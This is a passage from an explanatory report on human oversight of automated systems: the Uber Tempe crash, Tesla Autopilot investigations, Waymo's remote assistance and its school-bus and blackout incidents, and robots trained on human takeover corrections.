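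Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its software was driving. That left Vasquez as the only safeguard. She had been looking towards the bottom of the centre console for about five seconds, and looked up about one second before the impact. Her phone was streaming a television show, but her lawyers said she was looking at work messages on a different phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down.

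Uber originally had two people in each test car but later removed the second. It recorded its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. After the crash, it restored the second person, left Volvo's braking system on and made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that, according to Uber, the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

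### Who takes the blame

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and supervision as contributing factors. It called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, the prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that with nobody else in the car, such a crash was bound to happen.

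In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish uses the crash as an example of a wider pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish found the same pattern in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. News reports blamed the operators, but the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was in a crucial tank.

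The Tempe case only partly fits this. Vasquez could have prevented the crash by doing what Uber paid her to do, so she had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. Elish's point still applies to how prosecutors divided responsibility. Uber chose a one-second delay, no alarm, no backup braking and a single watcher, and any one of these decisions might have mattered as much as the glance at the phone. A company that needs someone to do what Bainbridge called an "impossible task" can't reasonably be surprised when that person fails.

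### Tesla's record on the road

Uber's driver was trained and paid to watch the car drive itself. Tesla has given the same job to ordinary car owners through FSD and the simpler Autopilot, which keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one ahead.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas had crashed into parked emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes, including 109 in which a Tesla had hit something in front of it and there was enough data to judge how long the hazard would have been visible. In 59 of those 109, it would have been visible for at least five seconds. The agency concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers were too weak for the freedom it gave them. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars and added stronger reminders through a software update. After further crashes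 in updated cars, NHTSA opened a second investigation in April 2024 into whether the recall had worked.

In August 2025, a jury in Miami considered who was to blame for a crash six years earlier. The driver of a Tesla on Autopilot had dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed, and Tesla argued that he alone was responsible. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let people use it on roads it wasn't designed for. Under SAE International's definitions, only Level 3 and 4 cars must enforce such limits themselves.

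The jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. Unlike the prosecutors in the Tempe case, the jury treated both the driver's distraction and the design that allowed it as causes of the death.

NHTSA also began investigating FSD in 2.88 million Teslas in October 2025, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a republished story from China's Xinhua news agency. The investigation followed 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws, for example by running red lights or changing into oncoming lanes. Fourteen of the reports involved crashes, with 23 people injured. The agency also planned to look at how FSD behaves near railway crossings. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in August 2026, a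 driver using FSD version 14.3.7 said the car failed to stop at an active crossing and nearly drove into a train.

Fatal crashes continue. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Tesla that crossed the central strip of a New Jersey highway and killed a man. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more from federal records. A system listed as "engaged" did not necessarily cause the crash, because carmakers have to report a crash if the system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds, and the driver may already have taken over. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) covers a crash in which the driver had overridden the system. Details that would help outsiders tell these cases apart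 are blacked out in the published records.

### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla says its systems make driving much safer. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven on Autopilot, compared with one per 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it and one per 702,000 miles for US drivers overall.

The main objection is that these groups drive on different roads. Suppose Autopilot made no difference to safety, and every Tesla crashed once per 4 million miles on motorways and once per million miles elsewhere. If 95% of Autopilot's miles and 30% of other miles were on motorways, cars on Autopilot would crash once per 3.5 million miles and the others once per 1.3 million, so Autopilot would look 2.7 times safer.

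The comparison with US drivers in general has further problems, because the national figures include older cars and different sorts of drivers and use a different definition of a crash. When Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted some of Tesla's earlier figures for road type and drivers' ages, Autopilot's apparent advantage over other Tesla driving disappeared.

In November 2025, Tesla began publishing more detailed figures for FSD, including separate ones for motorways and other roads. It reported about 5 million miles between major collisions in North America, compared with about 700,000 for the average US driver. Separating the roads answers part of the objection, but drivers still choose when to use FSD and can turn it off when the weather or traffic gets difficult. The figures also measure the car and its driver together. They could be good because FSD rarely makes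 dangerous mistakes or because drivers catch most of them, and the difference matters if Tesla wants to remove the driver.

On 3 September 2026, Tesla started commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the cars met federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

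### When the person drives and the machine guards

A car can also leave the driving to the person and use its automation to catch their mistakes. Toyota calls its version Guardian, and Gill Pratt led the Toyota research institute that developed it. The software continually calculates which combinations of steering and speed are safe. The driver has normal control within those limits, but near them the software combines the driver's input with its own correction, which can involve steering, braking or accelerating. Pratt compared this to the flight controls of a fighter jet. Toyota has demonstrated Guardian on test tracks, but there are no crash figures from ordinary roads to show how well the whole system works.

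David Abbink and colleagues at Delft University of Technology have worked on a gentler form of shared control, in which a motor turns the steering wheel slightly towards the path the software has calculated. The driver and the software both apply force to the wheel, so the driver can get more control by tensing their arms.

The driver keeps their hands on the wheel and feels what the software is doing, so there is no sudden takeover. In simulator tests, drivers took curves more accurately with this guidance. But it doesn't avoid Bainbridge's problem altogether. When Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015) switched off continuous guidance without warning, people who had grown used to it steered worse for a while. Guidance that acted only when the car strayed too far from its path caused less of this decline, but it also helped less.

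The best evidence for guarding comes from automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver hasn't responded. SAE International leaves it out of its levels because it acts only for a moment, so a car that has it may still be at Level 0. A partnership of carmakers and the US government compared millions of cars with and without it, and found that it cut crashes into the back of another vehicle by 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. For crashes with pedestrians, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a smaller reduction of 27%, and none on unlit roads at night.

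In 2024 the IIHS also looked at Level 2 systems from Nissan and BMW and found no convincing evidence that they prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by emergency braking and similar features. Emergency braking, which acts for only a second or two, has a large measured benefit, but independent data have not yet shown a benefit from systems that drive for hours.

Whether a person drives and a computer watches or the reverse, a crash usually requires both a mistake and a failure to catch it. But a person who watches a computer drive well for a year becomes less alert, which doesn't happen to a computer watching a person. If the computer misses something, the person is already steering and has some idea of what is happening. Having a computer as a guard can make drivers careless too, but the crash figures for emergency braking already include any such effect and still show a large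 benefit.

False alarms limit how much a guard can do, as they do for Auto GCAS. Some drivers have complained that their cars brake hard for no reason, which can cause a rear-end crash. A guard that could correct every kind of mistake would need most of the abilities of a self-driving car, and it would then be fair to ask why the person should still have to drive. Some people would want to, but a guard doesn't help those who can't drive at all.

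## Robotaxis that ask remote workers for help

A robotaxi can carry someone who can't drive, because nobody has to sit in the driver's seat. The leading US operator is Waymo, which grew out of the Google project that gave up on supervised driving. Waymo's cars do all the steering and braking themselves, but when the software can't interpret something, it can send a question to a worker in a distant office.

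Robotaxis that ask remote workers for help are using remote assistance, which the industry distinguishes from remote driving, a form of teleoperation. Interiano (2026), who works for Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, stresses in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the vehicle acts on a worker's advice only if it can do so safely.

### What the car asks, and what the worker can do

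Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares remote help to phoning a friend. Some requests are simple checks, such as whether anyone is still in the car or whether it needs cleaning. Others are for a way around an obstacle. If a removal van is blocking a narrow street, for example, the car sends a request, and Waymo's system passes it to an available worker trained for that kind of problem. The worker looks at the scene and suggests a path past the van. The car's software checks the path against current sensor data, then follows it, waits or rejects it. Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

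The software keeps working on the problem while it waits for a worker to answer. According to the letter, it resolves the vast majority of its questions before the answer arrives. It sometimes asks as an extra check, even when it could confidently continue.

Workers share a pool of questions from the whole fleet and usually answer each one within seconds. They don't watch particular cars. This avoids much of the problem that Bainbridge described, since nobody has to stay alert for hours while a machine works correctly. But the worker knows nothing about the scene beforehand and has little time to understand it. A car also won't ask for help if it doesn't detect its own mistake.

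Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 workers were on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. Half the workers were in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. A more experienced team, all in the United States, deals with crashes and the police.

The median one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds for the US offices and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A remote driver has to wait for the picture to arrive and then for the steering command to reach the car, so a driver in the Philippines would be half a second behind. At 30 mph (48 km/h), a car travels 6.7 metres in that time. This delay would make steering dangerous, but it matters little when a worker takes several seconds to read and answer a question. The scene may change during those seconds, so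 the car has to check the advice against the current view.

Waymo has one tool that lets a worker move a car. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, someone on the US team can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

Tesla, which started a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, gives its workers more control. According to Tesla's reply to Markey, they can change a car's path or nudge it a short distance. As a last resort, they can also drive it, but they can take over only when it is stopped or moving at 2 mph or less, and they can't drive it faster than 10 mph. Tesla says this lets a worker quickly move a badly placed car that would otherwise have to wait for someone to reach it.

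Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer had to climb into a Waymo during a shooting in Austin and drive it to a parking garage. Switching off the automated driving and moving the car took nearly a minute, and Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. A remote driver might have been quicker. But a link that lets an employee drive the car could also let an intruder drive it, and Aurora points out that this can't happen if the car has no remote driving control.

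### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Most of these details come from an inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, who wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026 and received their replies in February and March. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* summarises the answers, including some from later correspondence.

| Company | Can workers drive the vehicle remotely? | One-way delay |
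|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph prompt | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst |

All seven companies refused to say how often their workers intervene, and several called the figure a trade secret. May Mobility added that the numbers could be misleading because its rate keeps changing and companies count differently. Waymo wrote that its cars request help less often per mile than they used to, and that the number of requests isn't relevant because the car often resolves the situation before a worker responds.

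Those objections would justify publishing the figure with an explanation, not withholding it. The companies could report how often a vehicle had to wait for a person before continuing, which would exclude requests it resolved itself. Motional did reveal that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. This suggests that its software has improved at getting round obstacles, but the share could have fallen that far even if the total number of requests rose.

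Markey's office was also worried about the delays, citing research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That finding applies more to remote driving, which Tesla uses as a last resort, than to workers who answer questions, and the office acknowledges that nobody has established a safe limit on delay for remote assistance. The office also complained that Waymo's workers in the Philippines need only a local driving licence. Waymo trains them on US road rules, but it is the only company in the inquiry that uses workers abroad.

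### A wrong answer in Austin

The companies all told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but a case in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows how this can fail. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the case, based partly on video.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up children on an undivided road. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, and the worker answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. There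 was no crash.

The Waymo acted correctly until it received the worker's answer. Its ability to reject advice apparently didn't help, probably because of the kind of question it had asked. If a worker suggests a path through a cyclist, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist, but a car that asks whether a bus's signals are on may have little evidence of its own to challenge the answer.

Even a very reliable worker may not be reliable enough for such a question. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are on at 90%, and workers answer correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", Bayes' rule gives a chance of

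(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.083

so there is still about one chance in 12 that the signals are on. If a second worker independently gave the same answer, the chance would fall to about 0.09%. These figures are invented, and two workers looking at the same unclear image might make the same mistake. But waiting beside a bus costs a car perhaps half a minute, while passing it could kill a child. The car should therefore need much stronger evidence to go than to stay.

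Markey's office asked whether the worker lacked a US licence or had received an outdated picture. Neither seems likely, because the worker was in Michigan and the stop arms were out both before and after the worker answered. The four drivers who had already passed the bus might have misled the worker, or the question might have been hard to answer from the images.

As of September 2026, the NTSB had not determined the cause. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

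Waymo's problems with school buses go beyond one wrong answer. NHTSA began investigating how its cars behave around them in October 2025. Waymo finished updating the cars' software that November, eight weeks before the Austin case, and filed a recall in December. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's filing and reports that most of the incidents happened after the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The NTSB has described a remote worker's role only in the 12 January case, so better remote assistance might not prevent most of these incidents.

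### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a worker to confirm this. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. They sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

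The SFCTA, the city's transport planning authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo suspended the service until the next day. The company apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 but declined to say how many remote workers it has for each car on the road.

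The number of machines that one person can serve is called *fan-out*. It follows from the idea of neglect that Goodrich and Olsen's group studied with small wheeled robots. If a machine works alone for a time N and then needs a person's attention for a time I, then

fan-out = (N + I) / I

If a car needs 30 seconds of help after every 20 minutes of driving, the fan-out, or number of cars one worker can handle, is 20.5 / 0.5 = 41. Waymo has 3,000 cars and 70 workers, or about 43 cars per worker, although the cars aren't all on the road at once.

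A high ratio of cars to workers is weak evidence that the cars seldom need help. Seventy workers who take 30 seconds over each request can answer 140 a minute, or about 1.4 million a week. The fleet drives four million miles a week, so they could handle one request every 2.8 miles. The real rate is presumably much lower, because demand varies and a company needs spare capacity. Waymo's refusal to give Markey the figure matters because only Waymo knows how much lower the rate is.

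Fan-out is an average, so it can guide staffing only if the machines need help at different times. A blackout gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once. If 250 requests a minute reach workers who can answer 140, the queue grows by 110 every minute. After ten minutes, 1,100 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait almost eight minutes. If requests then drop to 100 a minute, the workers need another 27.5 minutes to clear the backlog.

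In a real queue, some cars resolve the problem without help and leave, while others get stuck behind a stalled car and join. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, notes that pictures from that day show some robotaxis blocking each other. A worker who takes requests in the order they arrive may therefore help a car that still can't move because another is blocking it. Smith suspects that sorting requests poorly can lengthen delays far more than a shortage of workers would.

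Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of questions. It began sending cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This makes economic sense because, in the example, answering all 250 requests a minute would take 125 workers, 55 more than on an ordinary day, and most of the extra workers would be idle until the next emergency. But Waymo had introduced the confirmations out of caution, and with fewer of them, people check fewer of the cars' decisions.

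Reducing requests from cars for help with dark traffic lights won't help much in a different emergency. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman says that an earthquake would have been a problem and calls the blackout "a shot across the bow". An earthquake might also disable the phone network, so cars couldn't reach remote workers. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations. Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, mentions Waymos that stalled, ran out of charge and needed towing in 2026, most notoriously on the Fourth of July.

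### Fewer crashes, and a ban from the freeway

Waymo's main safety figures cover crashes, so they don't show any of this. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports the company's results for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. By Waymo's analysis, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than comparable human drivers, 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

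To make the comparison, Waymo estimates how often human drivers crash in the areas where it operates and calculates how many crashes they would have had over the same distance. If those drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have 1,080 in 270 million miles, and an 82% reduction would leave about 194. Waymo (2024) lists separate comparisons for crashes reported to the police, crashes with any reported injury and crashes that set off an airbag. The airbag comparison helps because drivers often don't report minor collisions, but a crash that sets off an airbag is harder to overlook.

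These figures are much better evidence than Tesla's. They compare driving in the same places, and no driver chooses when to use the system or steps in to prevent crashes. Remote workers also answer too slowly to prevent them. Waymo lets the public read the descriptions in its crash reports to NHTSA, so outsiders can check part of the analysis.

The figures don't yet show much about deaths. Human drivers in the US average roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or about three in 270 million miles, which is too few for a firm comparison. Koopman also points out that Waymo keeps changing its software, so a record from earlier versions doesn't guarantee that a new one is safe in every situation. He roughly estimates that Waymo's cars break the law around school buses perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, although Waymo has said its cars do better than people.

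Waymo's cars could be much safer than human drivers overall but worse near school buses. The crash figures favour the cars as they are over human drivers, but Waymo had other options. Koopman notes that the Austin school district asked the company to keep its cars off the roads while school buses were running, and it refused. If it had agreed, it would have lost a few hours of business on school days.

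California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) faced a similar conflict on the freeways. In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars had 13 incidents around construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company then stopped using freeways until it could update the software (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

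Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo apparently tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

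Waymo replied that the incidents at the Route 101 closure involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also paused driverless freeway rides everywhere else. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The cars still run on other streets.

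The ban is compatible with the good crash record. Waymo began offering Californians freeway rides only in November 2025, so the 270 million miles probably include relatively few on freeways. The DMV didn't need to wait for someone to get hurt, because people working on a closed lane have little protection from a car at freeway speed, and similar incidents had continued after a recall.

The construction zones also show the main weakness of help on request. A car that doesn't recognise a closure won't request help with it, and Waymo's workers don't watch cars that haven't requested help. More workers or a faster connection wouldn't change this. Because the whole fleet runs similar software, other cars can easily make the same mistake.

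### Is this full autonomy?

Waymo calls its cars fully autonomous. It argues that the software makes every driving decision in real time and that remote workers only supply information, which the car can reject. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote operations and confirmed that they count as assistance rather than driving under the industry's definition. Andrew Miller also defends the arrangement in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous* (2026), and wants people to talk about the partnership between humans and automated vehicles as normal.

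Markey's office argues that cars that often need guidance rely heavily on people, regardless of who steers. Smith makes a more precise objection, based on the requirement that a Level 4 car reach a minimal risk condition by itself when it can't go on. If a car keeps moving safely or parks while it waits for an answer, he thinks Level 4 is the correct label. If it stops in a lane where a human driver wouldn't, Level 3 is arguably the better description, because the car depends on a person to get it out of a bad position. For four years he has been asking for the official definition to set a minimum standard for a minimal risk condition.

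One way to apply his test is to imagine that all 70 workers left at once. Cars that could finish their trips or park out of the way would be fully autonomous, however often they normally request help. Most of Waymo's cars might well pass on most days. During the blackout many did not, even though they could cross thousands of dark junctions and the workers were still answering as fast as they could. "Fully autonomous" therefore describes the driving better than the service, which also depends on remote workers, people who retrieve stalled cars and, too often, the police and fire brigade.

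Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about such limits. Waymo publishes far more than most of its competitors, but the public can't tell how many trips would fail without a worker's answer.

### What the rules require

No federal standard covers remote assistance in the United States. Senator Edward J. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the practice and is preparing a bill, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. His office says the bill will cover where the workers are, their qualifications, the delay in the connection and what companies have to report.

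Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the federal government was also developing safety requirements for how the cars behave. That month, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. The Department of Transportation also urged developers to fix the problem, and Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the department's warning that a vehicle that can't interact safely with those crews endangers the public.

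California has gone further, with new standards for remote workers and broader data-reporting requirements, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and driverless cars must then leave or stay out. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that companies have two minutes to carry out such an order and 30 seconds to answer a call from police or firefighters.

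During the blackout, Waymo took almost an hour to respond to the city in one case. The company told the hearing that the surge of requests from its cars had also slowed its emergency hotline. To meet the 30-second limit in the next blackout, Waymo will need hotline staff who aren't busy helping cars.

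## Home and factory robots that learn from human takeovers

Waymo's remote workers answer questions and leave the driving to the car. The robot company 1X gives its remote workers more control over NEO, a humanoid for household chores. NEO does a few jobs alone, and for others an employee in a virtual-reality (VR) headset can control its body from a distance. 1X trains the robot's software on these sessions, so customers who allow them are helping to build a robot that may later do the same chores, such as folding laundry, alone.

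### What NEO does, and what its owner agrees to

1X began taking orders for its home robot, NEO, in October 2025, at $20,000 for early delivery or $499 a month for a later subscription. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised in *NEO Home Robot* that it would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off lights from the first day. 1X says on its product page that the robot works "autonomously by default". If NEO doesn't know a chore, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee guides it. Owners can also pilot it themselves with a phone app and a VR headset.

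NEO's default autonomy is more limited than it seems. Bernt Børnich, chief executive of the company that makes NEO, admitted that remote operators would do most of the work at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that any task longer than 30 seconds is probably too much for NEO alone. Some jobs are off limits altogether. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that NEO can't pick up anything hot, sharp or very heavy.

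Børnich also said that 1X would ask early buyers to let operators look into their homes so that the company could collect training data. Owners decide when an operator may connect and which chores to do. They can also mark rooms as off limits and have the software blur people. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 1X says that owners can always opt out of helping to improve the robot. Opting out would limit what the company does with the recordings, but an operator would still see the home during a session.

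DroneXL (2025) reports that when The Wall Street Journal tested NEO in October 2025, every task required a remote operator. 1X had labelled two scenes in its launch video as autonomous: NEO answering the door and NEO putting away dishes. According to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), Børnich confirmed that no human controlled NEO in those scenes and said he hoped to ship a mostly autonomous robot in 2026. The Russian magazine Computerra reports that in another test, for the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, NEO failed to pick up an object from the floor and a person had to finish the tasks.

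These tests are old by the standards of robotics. In January 2026, 1X (2026) announced a model, trained on internet video and robot data, that it said would let NEO attempt tasks with unfamiliar objects. 1X has started production at a factory in Hayward, California, and plans the first private deliveries by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. In early November, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called the robot "upcoming". OODA Loop notes that 1X hasn't specified which functions will work without human help at launch, so buyers can't yet tell how much housework the robot will do on its own.

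A smaller company, Tau Robotics, already sends remotely piloted humanoids to clean homes in San Francisco. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) summarises a reporter's account of two visits. On the first, the robot struggled with the front steps, stalled repeatedly and left early. Tau blamed heat for shutting down the remote pilot's equipment. The second visit went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. Tau's co-founder said the robot could already vacuum and mop alone, and that Tau had done only a couple of hundred cleanings.

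### How a takeover becomes training data

Suppose a robot folding towels grasps two layers of cloth instead of one. While it works, its computer records the camera images, the positions of its joints and the commands to its motors. A person watching the video takes over, drops the extra layer, grasps the right one and gives control back. The computer marks when the takeover began and ended, and stores each image from the correction with the movement the person made in response. Engineers then retrain the robot's policy on the old and new recordings together, because training only on corrections could make it worse at everything else. They install the new policy, and in the next round people correct whatever mistakes it still makes.

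A correction can teach a robot more than another perfect demonstration because it starts from a mistake. An expert folding a towel rarely picks up two layers, so a robot that has seen only expert folding has no example of how to fix that mistake. After one small mistake, the robot is in a situation its training didn't cover, which makes another mistake more likely.

The effect grows quickly with the length of a task. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and after its first mistake does everything wrong. It will get an average of 37 steps wrong in a 100-step task and 114 in a 200-step task, about three times as many. A robot that recovers at once from each mistake would average one wrong step in 100 and two in 200.

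Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) addressed this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* with a method called *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation. The learner practises, an expert labels each situation it reached with the right action, and the learner trains on all the data collected so far. Earlier work had shown that a copied policy's total error can grow with the square of the task's length. With DAgger, it grows only in proportion to the length, provided that the robot can recover from its mistakes, as it usually can after dropping a towel but not a glass.

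One test of DAgger used a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. Extra laps of ordinary demonstration barely helped, because they were all much alike and didn't show how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart stopped falling off.

The original DAgger method is awkward for physical robots because the expert has to give the right action while the learner is still steering. In *HG-DAgger* (2019), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues let the expert take control whenever the learner seemed unsafe and kept the expert's actions as training data. Most takeover systems now work roughly this way.

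The recording includes poor commands from just before each correction, which the robot shouldn't learn to copy. If a person takes a second to react and the computer records 20 commands a second, there are about 20 of them each time. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023) gave those commands less weight in training and the corrections more. On real robots, their system's success rate was 27% better than that of the best earlier method they tested.

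Even a successful intervention can be a bad example for a robot to learn from. Plus One Robotics supplies software for robot arms that pick parcels in warehouses, and its remote workers help when the software's confidence is low. Its chief executive, Erik Nieves, told Robotics 24/7 in 2024 that the company leaves some interventions out of its training data. If a box bursts, for instance, a robot trained on the intervention might learn to put each loose item on the conveyor, but the sorting machines further along handle only whole parcels.

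If an employee pilots NEO through a whole load of laundry in a scheduled session, the recording is a demonstration, and it is valuable because it comes from a real home. A recording counts as a correction in the DAgger sense only if NEO tries the chore first and the employee steps in when something goes wrong.

### Practice combined with correction

A robot that only copies people also learns their hesitations and mistakes. *Reinforcement learning* lets it improve through trial and error, by making actions that lead to success more likely. But a robot with no guidance may try thousands of times before it succeeds once. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used human corrections to shorten this search in a system called HIL-SERL.

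For each task, the group recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations and trained a small network to judge from images whether the task was complete. The robot arm then practised and was rewarded only for success. When it got stuck, a person took over with a 3D mouse. The software stored the demonstrations and corrections in a separate memory and drew half of every training batch from it, so a few minutes of human help still influenced training alongside hours of the robot's own attempts.

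The group advised operators against long takeovers that complete the task, because the software then tends to overestimate how promising the robot's position was before the takeover. A better correction gets the arm out of trouble and lets the robot do the rest.

The tasks included inserting a memory card into a computer's motherboard, assembling furniture, fitting a timing belt and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Most took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the belt took six. During training, the share of time a person was in control fell almost to zero. The robots trained with HIL-SERL then succeeded in every test trial, taking 5.4 seconds per attempt on average. Policies that only imitated people, using a comparable amount of human data, succeeded about half the time on average and took 9.6 seconds.

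That is strong evidence that a robot can learn from corrections until it no longer needs them, at least for a single task in a fixed laboratory setting. But someone had to be present throughout training, however little they steered. If a robot needed two hours of training for each of 50 household chores, someone would have to supervise it for 100 hours in each home, unless what it learned in one home also worked in others.

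Physical Intelligence (2025) applied a similar idea to a general-purpose model in *π∗0.6*. It is a vision-language-action model like those that wheelchair users might one day correct with a joystick. A second network estimates how much longer the task will take, and the software uses this to judge each stretch of movement:

advantage = time expected before − (time spent + time expected after)

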